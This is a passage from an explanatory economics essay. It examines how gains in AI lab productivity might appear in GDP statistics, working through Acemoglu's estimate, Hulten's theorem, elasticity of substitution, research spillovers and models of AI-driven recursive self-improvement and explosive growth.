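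The modest scenario uses almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate. Its annual gain is higher mainly because the change takes six years instead of ten. Korinek and colleagues place the OECD's estimates, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in the same range as this scenario. GDP is 1.6% higher by 2030 in the modest scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one.

The estimates in the table cover a thirtyfold range, although they all use much the same arithmetic. A forecaster can use the formula to work out what inputs a given gain would require, but not to determine which inputs are right. National statistics won't provide the answer soon either, because even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would take about nine years to stand out from the noise.

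### Acemoglu's view in 2026

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to profitably automate about 5% of tasks over the next decade, raising TFP by about 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argued that automation pays only when machines are much cheaper or better than workers, and that the cost of fitting AI into a business can use up the gain.

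He also told Lichtenberg that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any intellectual work. This is consistent with the ceiling in his formula. He doubts that AGI is near, because current models cannot sense the mood of a group or connect ideas across distant fields, and they fail where human judgement matters most.

The evidence on whole jobs partly supports Acemoglu, since the models in Hong's trial fell short of the standard for an employee. But METR's time horizons are growing so fast that a judgement about what models cannot do may soon be out of date.

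Acemoglu called AI "potentially very important and transformative" and argued that democratic institutions should decide its direction, in a Twitter exchange collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He suspects that the labs are building "distorted intelligence" that will malfunction more often as people demand more of it. If he is right, firms will have to spend more on checking AI's work, so they will save less by using it.

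The national data fit his estimate so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. With so little adoption, though, the effect would be small at this stage under every estimate in the table except perhaps the extreme scenario.

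### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity in his model. He includes two of them in his estimate: taking over some tasks and helping workers with others.

Acemoglu leaves out improvements in work that machines already do, such as better software for IT security, reasoning that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. The omission was reasonable for the first wave of adoption, but it matters more over time. Once a firm has handed a task to AI, each better model improves a task that a machine already performs, and the estimate excludes that gain.

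He also leaves out new tasks, meaning useful work that nobody could do before. He thinks they could raise productivity much more than the channels he counts, but he does not see AI companies concentrating on them, and some new tasks would be harmful. To illustrate the harm, he uses a study of Instagram and TikTok, which found that people would pay for the platforms as long as others use them, but would prefer that nobody used them. He roughly estimates from the study that the platforms bring in $53 per user each month while lowering welfare by $19. If AI raised GDP by 2% through activities like these, welfare would fall by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative.

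Acemoglu's estimate leaves out AI's effect on science, which is the omission that matters most for the labs. He mentions AI systems from Google DeepMind that predict protein shapes and propose new crystals, and he accepts that changes to the process of science could be revolutionary, but he sets them aside in one sentence. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the working paper, objects to dismissing the most important channels so briefly.

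Acemoglu gives two reasons for the exclusion. The first is that many current discussions focus on automating tasks and assisting workers. That was true in 2024, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do. The exclusion therefore depends on his second reason, that large-scale scientific advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

If AI speeds up research at the labs, the better models that result would raise the formula's inputs. More work would be exposed to AI, AI would be cost-effective in more of that work, and each use would save more labour. Suppose AI became cost-effective in 80% of exposed tasks and saved 60% of the labour in them. Even with exposure still at 20%, the TFP gain would be 5.1%, nearly eight times Acemoglu's estimate. Because he holds the inputs fixed, his estimate assumes that automated research will matter little, so the 0.66% is not evidence that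 it will.

Events in 2026 count against that assumption for research done mostly on computers. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up research there. In mathematics, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite that solution as a sign that the explosion in capabilities technologists predicted is already happening.

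His conclusion about output could still hold, because a discovery adds to GDP only after someone turns it into a product or a better way of working. Aghion and Bunel point out that an AI can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories still have to test them. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, such physical work slows research so much that faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

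Moll and Imas also expect long delays. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That is about twice the usual US rate, so even economists who argue against explosive growth now expect far more from AI than Acemoglu does. His estimate covers the ten years to 2034, so discoveries made in 2026 would have more than seven years to reach the rest of the economy.

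## What happens when the gain is very large

Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate both use spending shares from before the gain. But a large gain makes a product much cheaper, and customers may then spend a larger or smaller share of their income on it. If they do, an estimate based on the old share will be too high or too low.

Economists measure customers' response by the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases of a product rise, compared with purchases of everything else, when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of AI services falls by 90%. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy about 3.2 times as much and spend about a third as much. If it is 1, they buy ten times as much and spend the same. If it is 2, they buy 100 times as much and spend ten times as much. Products with an elasticity below 1, like flour and ovens, are called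 complements, and those with an elasticity above 1, like two brands of bread, are called substitutes.

### Correcting for a share that moves

Hulten's theorem holds for each small step of a large gain as long as the share is up to date. Baqaee and Farhi use this to extend the theorem:

log change in output ≈ λ × ln A + ½ × (dλ / d ln A) × (ln A)²

Here A is the gain as a multiple, such as 10 for a tenfold gain, and λ is the sector's Domar weight before the gain. The first term is the fixed-share formula used so far. The second-order term depends on how fast the Domar weight changes as productivity rises. It includes ½ because the weight changes gradually as productivity rises, so its average change along the way is about half its total change.

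How fast the weight changes depends on the economy. In Baqaee and Farhi's simplest case, labour is the only input, workers move freely between sectors, and a single elasticity θ describes what customers buy. Then

dλ / d ln A = λ × (1 − λ) × (θ − 1)

With complements, θ − 1 is negative, so the sector's share shrinks as the sector improves, and a large gain adds less than the theorem predicts. With substitutes, the share grows and the gain adds more. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the share stays constant and the formula from the threshold calculation, share × ln(gain), is exact. The factor 1 − λ appears because the share of a sector that already takes nearly all spending can't grow much further.

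The correction hardly matters for small gains. If a sector that accounts for 0.5% of GDP becomes 10% more productive and the elasticity is 0.5, the correction lowers the rise in output from 0.0477% to 0.0465%.

The correction also depends on whether workers can change jobs. If they can't, the last factor becomes 1 − 1/θ, which doubles the correction when the elasticity θ is 0.5. After a productivity loss, workers can't move into the failing sector to support it, which is part of why losing electricity does so much damage. After a gain, workers the sector no longer needs can't move to where they would be more useful.

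### Oil prices and postwar productivity

Baqaee and Farhi applied the correction to the oil crises of the 1970s. OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, cut supply. Revolution and war in the Middle East cut it further. The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Spending on crude rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979.

They estimate the loss of oil supply at 13%, measured against the earlier trend in production. Multiplying that by oil's original 1.8% share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the old and new shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%. The 13% is a rough estimate, but using the average share makes the output loss 2.6 times as large whatever the loss of supply. This correction assumes that lost supply caused the whole rise in oil's share.

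The same correction lowers long-run productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi added up the TFP growth of US industries between 1948 and 2014. With each industry weighted by its 1948 share, the total was about 87%. With shares updated every year, it was 68%. Industries that improved quickly became cheaper and took a smaller share of spending, while slower ones took a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Complementarity may not explain the whole shift, since people also buy different things as they get richer, and the calculation does not separate the two causes.

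In both cases, Baqaee and Farhi could look up how the shares had moved. A forecaster can't, and has to assume an elasticity instead.

### One sector at three elasticities

For very large gains, even the corrected formula fails. With a 0.5% share, an elasticity of 0.5 and a hundredfold gain, it predicts that output will fall by 0.3%, although a productivity gain cannot reduce output in an efficient economy. Baqaee and Farhi also give an exact formula for an economy with mobile labour. When only one sector improves, it becomes

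new output / old output = [1 − s + s × A^(θ − 1)]^(1 / (θ − 1))

where s is the sector's share before the gain. To check it for a tenfold gain at an elasticity of 0.5, start with 10^(−0.5), which is 0.316. Multiplying by the share of 0.005 gives 0.00158, and adding 0.995 gives 0.99658. Raising that to the power −2 gives 1.0069, a rise of 0.69%. At an elasticity of 1 the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches A^s.

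| Gain in a sector with 0.5% of GDP | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | +0.29% | +0.35% | +0.50% |
| 10-fold | +0.69% | +1.16% | +4.5% |
| 100-fold | +0.91% | +2.33% | +49.5% |
| Unlimited | +1.01% | No limit | No limit |
| *Sector's share after a 100-fold gain* | *0.05%* | *0.5%* | *33%* |

The three columns are close together for a doubling, but for a hundredfold gain the highest figure is more than 50 times the lowest, even though the sector starts at the same size in each case.

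With complements, an unlimited gain adds about 1% to output in total. That is half of the two-point threshold for one year of data, so the gain would be too small to detect even if it all arrived in a single year. Spreading it over several years would make it even harder to detect. The labs' share of GDP would have to be about 1%, twice the generous figure used here, before an unlimited gain could reach the threshold. We could therefore learn almost nothing from ordinary productivity statistics about how good the labs have become.

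With an elasticity of 2, the labs would cross the same threshold by becoming five times as productive in a year. Under the fixed-share formula, they would have to become 55 times as productive. A hundredfold gain adds nearly 50% at that elasticity, but the formula gives only 2.3% because it leaves out the sector's growth from 0.5% of GDP to a third.

The right-hand column makes the strong assumption that the elasticity stays at 2 throughout a hundredfold gain. Substitution can produce even stranger results when industries supply each other. Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, give an example in which the elasticity is 1.5 and two industries are each other's main suppliers. If both became about 67% more productive, their prices would fall to zero. Nakano and Nishimura attribute this to the model's mathematical form, which lets firms replace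 labour without limit. Real firms would run into some limit first, so these formulas are a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

### Infinite software

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask how much GDP would rise if AI made software infinitely productive at everything it now does. Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, GDP would rise by about 2%.

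If tasks are complements, production needs all of them, and the scarcest ones, called weak links, limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of computers. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Infinite software would remove one limit on production and leave the others in place.

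Their formula for the ceiling is

new output / old output = [1 / (1 − s)]^(θ / (1 − θ))

With a share of 0.02 and an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ratio is 1/0.98, or 1.02. The result that GDP rises by the sector's own share therefore holds only when the elasticity is 0.5.

The ceiling also assumes that the people and machines now producing software stay in that work. If they could move to other work, as in Baqaee and Farhi's economy, they would raise output there too, which would multiply the ratio by another 1/0.98.

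| Elasticity | Infinite software, other inputs stay put | Infinite software, inputs move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +2.7% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +8.4% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The same difference explains why the unlimited gain in the earlier table was 1% rather than 0.5%. Half of the 1% comes from the abundant service and half from the workers who move elsewhere.

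The most important assumption is that the set of tasks stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti calculate the value of unlimited amounts of what software already does. If better software also takes over work that people do now, the relevant share is much larger than 2%. They also calculate this case for cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by a little under 20% at their preferred value of 0.3. Either rise would be obvious in the statistics if it happened within a few years.

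Their account of economic history suggests that most of the benefit comes from automating new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth through 2023 would have been lost. Machines would have kept improving, but only at work that was already automated, and the remaining human work would have held output back.

The 87% is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their method gives no figure for the loss. The qualitative point needs less data because it follows from complementarity. The gain from improving AI at what it already does is limited, and extending AI to more work raises that limit.

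### Evidence that AI services are complements

Most of the labs' customers are firms, so the elasticity that matters most is how readily firms replace other inputs, especially labour, with AI. Households' choices matter too, because they can switch to products that firms make with more AI. Baqaee and Farhi work out how much weight each gets in the case of energy. By their formula, if only a tenth of industries used an input that made up 0.5% of GDP, firms' choices would get about 95% of the weight and households' choices 5%.

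Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how readily firms replace labour with capital in general. In a review, Gechert and colleagues (2022) favour an elasticity of 0.3, and two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because these estimates also include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines. Korinek and colleagues, whose team includes Jones, chose 0.5. That value originally comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates are above 1.

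The history of computers also points to complements. The share of business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to about 3%, even though firms use far more computing power. Falling prices have outweighed rising quantities, as they do when the elasticity is below 1.

These studies are mostly about machines that existed before modern AI. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, treat AI chips as a separate kind of capital, whose quality-adjusted stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between this capital and a combination of skilled workers and other equipment.

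An elasticity of 0.89 makes them complements, but it is close enough to 1 that this matters little for moderate gains. In the example with a 0.5% share, a tenfold gain would add 1.02%, compared with 1.16% at an elasticity of 1. An unlimited gain would add at most 4.7%, which is enough to show in productivity statistics if it arrived quickly. The estimate comes from a period when few firms used AI for much of their work, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do whole jobs.

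Studies of employment are also inconclusive. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite one that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another found that firms that adopted AI later employed more people.

### Why AI may differ from earlier computing

The semiconductor industry's share of GDP stayed modest even as its output grew enormously. That history may be a poor guide to AI if, as Korinek and McKelvey suggest, AI comes to replace workers instead of helping them. If AI can do a whole job, an employer can choose between AI and a worker, which makes the two substitutes.

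The evidence may be mixed because AI can do only part of some jobs but all of others. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones attributes this to weak links, since radiologists do more than read scans. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

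The elasticity could therefore rise as AI improves. Suppose the labs start at 0.5% of GDP and their productivity rises tenfold three times. During the first tenfold gain, AI only helps people with parts of their jobs, and the elasticity is 0.5. Then AI becomes able to do whole jobs, and the elasticity rises to 2. The first gain adds 0.7% to output, the second 1.4% and the third 14%. The fixed-share formula predicts 1.2% each time, which is too high for the first gain and far too low for the third. No one could predict the change from the early data.

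The labs' recent sales look more like the substitutes case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share of GDP rose about fivefold in a year. Korinek and McKelvey found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling about 16-fold a year. If falling prices were the only reason for the extra spending, the elasticity of substitution would be about 1.6.

That figure is almost certainly too simple. Many customers were buying AI for the first time, and many paid for new capabilities rather than cheaper versions of old ones. The share of income going to computers also rose in the late 1990s before it fell. One would expect a new product to grow rapidly for a few years under either elasticity.

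A single lab's sales are even harder to interpret. Baqaee and Farhi note that sectors tend to be complements, while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes. If Anthropic's models became far better than OpenAI's, customers could switch, and Anthropic's share of GDP would rise even if the industry's share fell. The labs' combined share is therefore a better guide for forecasters to which case applies.

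Economists also disagree about substitution inside the labs. Cotra's estimate of how much faster a lab's staff must work assumed an elasticity of 1 between researchers and computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity in two ways. The estimate based on the total amount of computing power is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate based on the number of experiments a lab can run near the scale of its largest models is −0.10. This is indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An estimate for the whole economy deserves little confidence when the choice of what to measure can reverse the answer for a single activity.

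### Objections to the weak-links assumption

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for containing little that is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, speeding up a task that holds up production is worth a lot of money, so companies would direct research towards it. These weak links would then improve sooner than past averages suggest.

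The essay also proposes adding digital workers to the model. Tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks because human labour grows slowly. If AI can act as a worker, companies can add labour by buying more computing power. A further objection is that the model treats people and machines as alternatives within each task. If people instead use AI to help with the tasks that hold up production, better AI eases those bottlenecks directly, without replacing anyone.

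These objections are about how long the other 98% of the economy would stay as it is, and they don't change the arithmetic of infinite software. The essay concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a working model, and it doesn't estimate how much they would matter. Self-driving cars are also a practical reason for caution. Jones points out that they are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after they showed promise in a 2005 race, despite the large rewards for finishing the job.

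An elasticity somewhat below 1 is probably the better assumption for current AI services, because most of them still help with only parts of jobs. That assumption becomes less reliable as AI takes on more whole jobs. If AI services remain complements, the labs' combined share of GDP should eventually level off and fall as their prices drop, as the share for computers did after 2000. If the share instead kept rising for years while prices collapsed, well after most firms had adopted AI, that would be much stronger evidence of substitution than the growth so far.

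## Why the sales share can understate research

Even an up-to-date share of GDP measures only what customers pay a lab. Research also has benefits that nobody pays the lab for, many of which arrive years after the work. Research violates several assumptions of Hulten's theorem, and the resulting error can be much larger than the error from using an outdated share.

### How ideas differ from bread

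A loaf of bread feeds one household once, but a bakery that discovers a better recipe can use it every day afterward, and every other bakery could use it at the same time. If other bakeries copy the recipe without paying, the first bakery's sales don't include the benefit they get from it.

Ideas accumulate, so one year's research can affect output for decades. Hulten's theorem holds the economy's stocks fixed and gives the effect of a productivity gain on current output. Suppose each year of a lab's research raises national output by 0.1% in every later year, and the lab permanently doubles its pace. After one year, output is 0.1% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after ten years it is 1% higher. The theorem gives a single rise in the level of output for the doubling, but faster research can raise the growth rate.

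Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this property to explain why growth models have increasing returns. An economy with twice as many workers and machines could produce twice as much with the ideas it already had. Doubling the ideas as well would therefore more than double output, whereas Hulten's theorem assumes constant returns.

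Nonrival ideas also conflict with the assumption that price equals marginal cost. A lab pays once to train a model and then a small amount for each answer. If it charged only that small amount, it would never recover the cost of the research, so it has to charge a markup.

The theorem also assumes no spillovers. But if one lab finds a cheaper way to train models and its rivals copy it, the rivals' customers benefit while the first lab's sales may even fall.

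### Weights that allow for markups and spillovers

Suppose the bakery in the bread economy now adds a 25% markup to its costs. It still sells $100 of bread, but its costs are $80, and flour is 40% of them, or $32. The mill's Domar weight falls from 0.4 to 0.32. Yet with the flexible recipe, 1% more flour still makes 0.4% more bread, so the correct weight is still 0.4. Economists can get this weight by dividing the bakery's spending on flour by its costs instead of its sales. The result is called the cost-based Domar weight.

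Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, uses these weights to compare what an innovation is worth to society with what it is worth to the innovator. For a firm that finds a cheaper way to make its product, the private value is the cost it saves. Before any workers or customers move, the comparison is

value to society / value to the innovator = innovator's markup × (cost-based Domar weight / ordinary Domar weight)

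For US public firms in 2015, the value to society was 14% or 26% higher on average, depending on the measure of markups. Between 41% and 48% of that excess came from markups further down the supply chain. The rest came from the innovator's own markup, which its sales already include. An ordinary Domar weight therefore understated the gain by only about 6% to 12%. A correction of that size would raise the generous 0.5% weight for the labs to at most about 0.56%.

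An innovation also moves workers between firms, which affects output when the firms' markups differ. A worker at a firm with a 50% markup produces output that sells for 1.5 times the wage, compared with 1.1 times at a firm with a 10% markup. If a cheaper production method lets the second firm hire a worker away from the first, the economy loses output worth 40% of the wage, which partly offsets the cost saving. Okumura finds that these moves reduce the benefit to society when the innovator has less than 5% of its market. For larger innovators they can raise or reduce it, so sales can overstate the value of an innovation as well as understate it.

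Spillovers matter much more. Okumura adds the knowledge spillovers that Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2013 and finds that research by patenting firms returns 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm. Bloom and colleagues had put the social return at 55.0% and the private return at 20.7%, a ratio of less than 3. The ratios differ mainly because Bloom and colleagues count the output that an innovator takes from its rivals as part of its private return. Okumura argues that most of this output has no value to the innovator at the margin.

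If the multiple of 6.24 applied to AI labs, doubling their productivity would eventually add roughly 2% to national output, compared with the 0.35% implied by a sales share of 0.5%. That is about the detection threshold for one year of data, but spillovers take years to arrive. The multiple is also an average for firms that patent, and patenting an invention makes it public, so a lab that keeps its methods secret may produce smaller spillovers.

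Some fields also produce more useful ideas for other fields. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021), Liu and Ma use patent citations to trace which fields build on which. They give each field a weight that resembles a Domar weight, with citations in place of purchases. It includes the field's own share of final spending, plus part of the weight of each field that draws on its ideas. The mill had a weight of 0.4 without selling anything to households, and a field of research can likewise matter a lot without selling much.

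Liu and Ma discount benefits that arrive later, so a government that cares more about the distant future should put more weight on fields that many others build on. Their weights are a guide to dividing research spending and do not predict GDP over the next few years, but they show that a field's sales can be a poor measure of its importance to growth.

### A delay followed by a jump

Faster research could go unrecorded in productivity statistics and then have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading lab has sales of 0.2% of GDP. For two years its research runs three times as fast as before, so it makes six years' worth of progress, but it keeps the new models for its own use. Its products and sales share hardly change. Even if statisticians recorded the tripling in full, the gain in output would be only about 0.22% by Hulten's theorem (0.2% × ln 3). They record almost none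 of it, because they value research at cost.

Acemoglu's formula multiplies the share of GDP spent on affected tasks by the average cost saving. He held both inputs fixed and left out AI's effect on science, but both inputs change once the lab releases its best model.

| | Acemoglu's inputs | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks, share of GDP | 4.6% | 30% |
| Average cost saving in those tasks | 14.4% | 50% |
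| Implied TFP gain | 0.66% | 15% |

The gain depends on how much users spend on the affected tasks, which is 30% of GDP, or 150 times the lab's sales. This is consistent with Hulten's theorem, because measured productivity rises at the firms whose tasks became cheaper.

The 15% figure is approximate because the saving is so large. An economy that saves 15 cents on every dollar can produce about 18% more with the same resources, even if nobody changes what they buy.

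The gain would show sooner if firms adopted the model faster. If they took five years, the extra 14 points or so would add nearly 3 points to annual growth, enough to stand out in a single year. If they took twenty, it would add about 0.7 points a year, and economists would need about eight years of data to notice.

The lab's sales would probably rise sooner. If it charged its customers a tenth of what they saved, its sales would eventually reach 1.5% of GDP, more than seven times their earlier share.

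No data link six years of AI progress to the two inputs in the right-hand column. A two-year wait is also unlikely in a competitive market, because a lab that held back its best models would lose customers to rivals. If the lab released improvements every few months, output would rise more gradually. Firms would still need time to put each model to use, so productivity would lag behind research.

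### A share that rises as AI improves

Improvements in AI may also increase the AI industry's share of GDP. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI can replace some workers and other workers build AI. As in Hulten's theorem, a 1% rise in AI productivity raises GDP by 1% times AI's share of GDP, but that share grows as AI replaces more workers.

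Their general formula allows for different kinds of workforce. If there are three equally important groups of workers, and only those whom AI can't replace build it, the formula simplifies to

AI's share of GDP = (A − 1) / (3 × (A + 1))

Here A is the productivity of AI, on a scale where AI first becomes worth using at 1.

| AI productivity | AI's share of GDP | GDP (without AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
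| 1 | 0% | 100 |
| 2 | 11% | 104 |
| 4 | 20% | 116 |
| 6 | 24% | 127 |

If AI productivity rises from 2 to 6, a forecaster who keeps the sales share at 11% will predict a 13% rise in GDP, but GDP in the model rises by 22%. The share cannot exceed a third, because AI can replace only one of the three groups.

This is a case of the substitution described in the previous section, with AI and the replaceable workers as perfect substitutes. In this version of the model, people build all the AI, so the share grows without AI improving itself.

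### AI that helps to make AI

When a lab uses its own models as an input, an improvement lowers its costs more than once. Suppose AI services make up half the cost of producing AI services. A method that cuts costs by 1% makes half of the lab's inputs 1% cheaper, which cuts costs by another 0.5%, then by 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − AI's share of the cost), so the gain is limited and one-time as long as people and chips still account for part of the cost.

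Feedback through research can be stronger, because each improvement also affects how quickly the next one arrives. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. They measure each link by an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

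a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of new improvements, b is their effect on model capability, and c is the effect of capability on the pace of new improvements. In most industries a is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, even though AI helps improve itself. If c rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In this model it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines improve.

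Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close the labs are to progress that sustains its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. To reach that threshold, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They find that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, well below the threshold but rising. The 9% estimate relies on labs' reports of how much faster their engineers work, so the true figure could be above the threshold.

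### The condition for explosive growth

Faster AI research can also affect the rest of the economy, which then pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in another, as when better chips let a lab run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. If the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

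Erdil and Besiroglu give a simpler condition for an economy with one kind of technology:

β + λ/φ > 1

β is the percentage rise in output from 1% more capital, which can include AI workers. λ is how strongly extra research spending speeds up progress, and φ is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose output rises by 1% and the economy keeps investing the same fractions of it in capital and research. The capital stock eventually grows by 1%, which raises output by β%. Research spending also grows by 1%, which eventually raises technology, and so output, by (λ/φ)%. If β and λ/φ add up to more than 1, each rise in output leads to a larger one.

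Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which imply that λ/φ is about 0.32. Growth would then be explosive only if β were above 0.68. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of US business income at 42% in 2023, which makes β 0.42, so growth today is not explosive. To reach the threshold, machines would have to take over work worth another 26% of output, or about 45% of the work people now do.

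The threshold is much lower in Davidson and colleagues' model, which treats software and chips as separate fields of research. Its inputs are labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. According to their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Chip research accounts for much of the difference, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production.

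In a simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. Output in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real output cannot be infinite, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model limited it.

Both results depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. The 13% threshold therefore applies to an economy without them, and the real threshold could be much higher. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important and accept that they would weaken the feedback as AI workers became abundant, but also show that growth could still become explosive if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough.

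Faster research at the labs may also not be enough to raise growth dramatically. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review that fully automating production would do so. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Bottlenecks inside the labs

Research itself has weak links. Even if AI writes code and runs calculations instantly, Jones points out, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for how much such tasks limit a lab. With unlimited AI labour, the most research it could do, compared with its human researchers working alone, is

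maximum research = [1 / (1 − m)]^(1 / (1 − σ))

where m is the share of research tasks that AI can perform and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Maximum at elasticity 0.3 | Maximum at elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 370 times |

Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy. The ceiling on gains is low while people do half of the tasks, as it was for infinite software, but it rises steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks. A lab could therefore see only modest gains for years and then speed up sharply.

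To speed up progress, a lab needs AI that can do more tasks, and it has to run enough AI researchers to do them. Tadepalli's model holds the number of chips fixed, so if AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power as before for each one, the lab has to spread the same chips more thinly. Progress accelerates only if AI takes over tasks fast enough and the computing power it needs for each one also falls fast enough, and success at one can't make up for failure at the other.

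He expresses each condition as a return to research, which has to be above 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For making AI cheaper to run, it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress sustains its own acceleration in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty is about the cost of running AI. Acceleration sustains itself in none of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency improves most slowly, and in 85% of those in the fifth where it improves fastest.

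*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites higher estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put the returns in three areas of AI research at between 1.2 and 1.9 once AI does all the research. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a lab would then make what is now a year's progress in about five weeks.

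A shortage of computing power for experiments could well slow progress. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those a lab needs to train models and test ideas. If a lab has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, AI researchers who propose 1,000 can't test them all. They could still choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, so limited computing power doesn't have to stop progress. It's unclear how much this would help, because the two estimates in the previous section point in opposite directions.

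Cunningham and colleagues add shortages of data and of computing power for training to the possible bottlenecks. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become very good at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without getting much better at the work other firms need. Research inside a lab could then accelerate for years with little effect on GDP, even if customers adopted its models quickly.

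### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti put feedback and weak links into the same model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more ideas. In one version, they base the pace of improvement on the whole US private business sector since 1950, and in the other they assume that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

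| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' productivity growth, above workers' | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks people do | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Result | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Infinite income around 2060 |

They also give an approximate formula for the strength of feedback:

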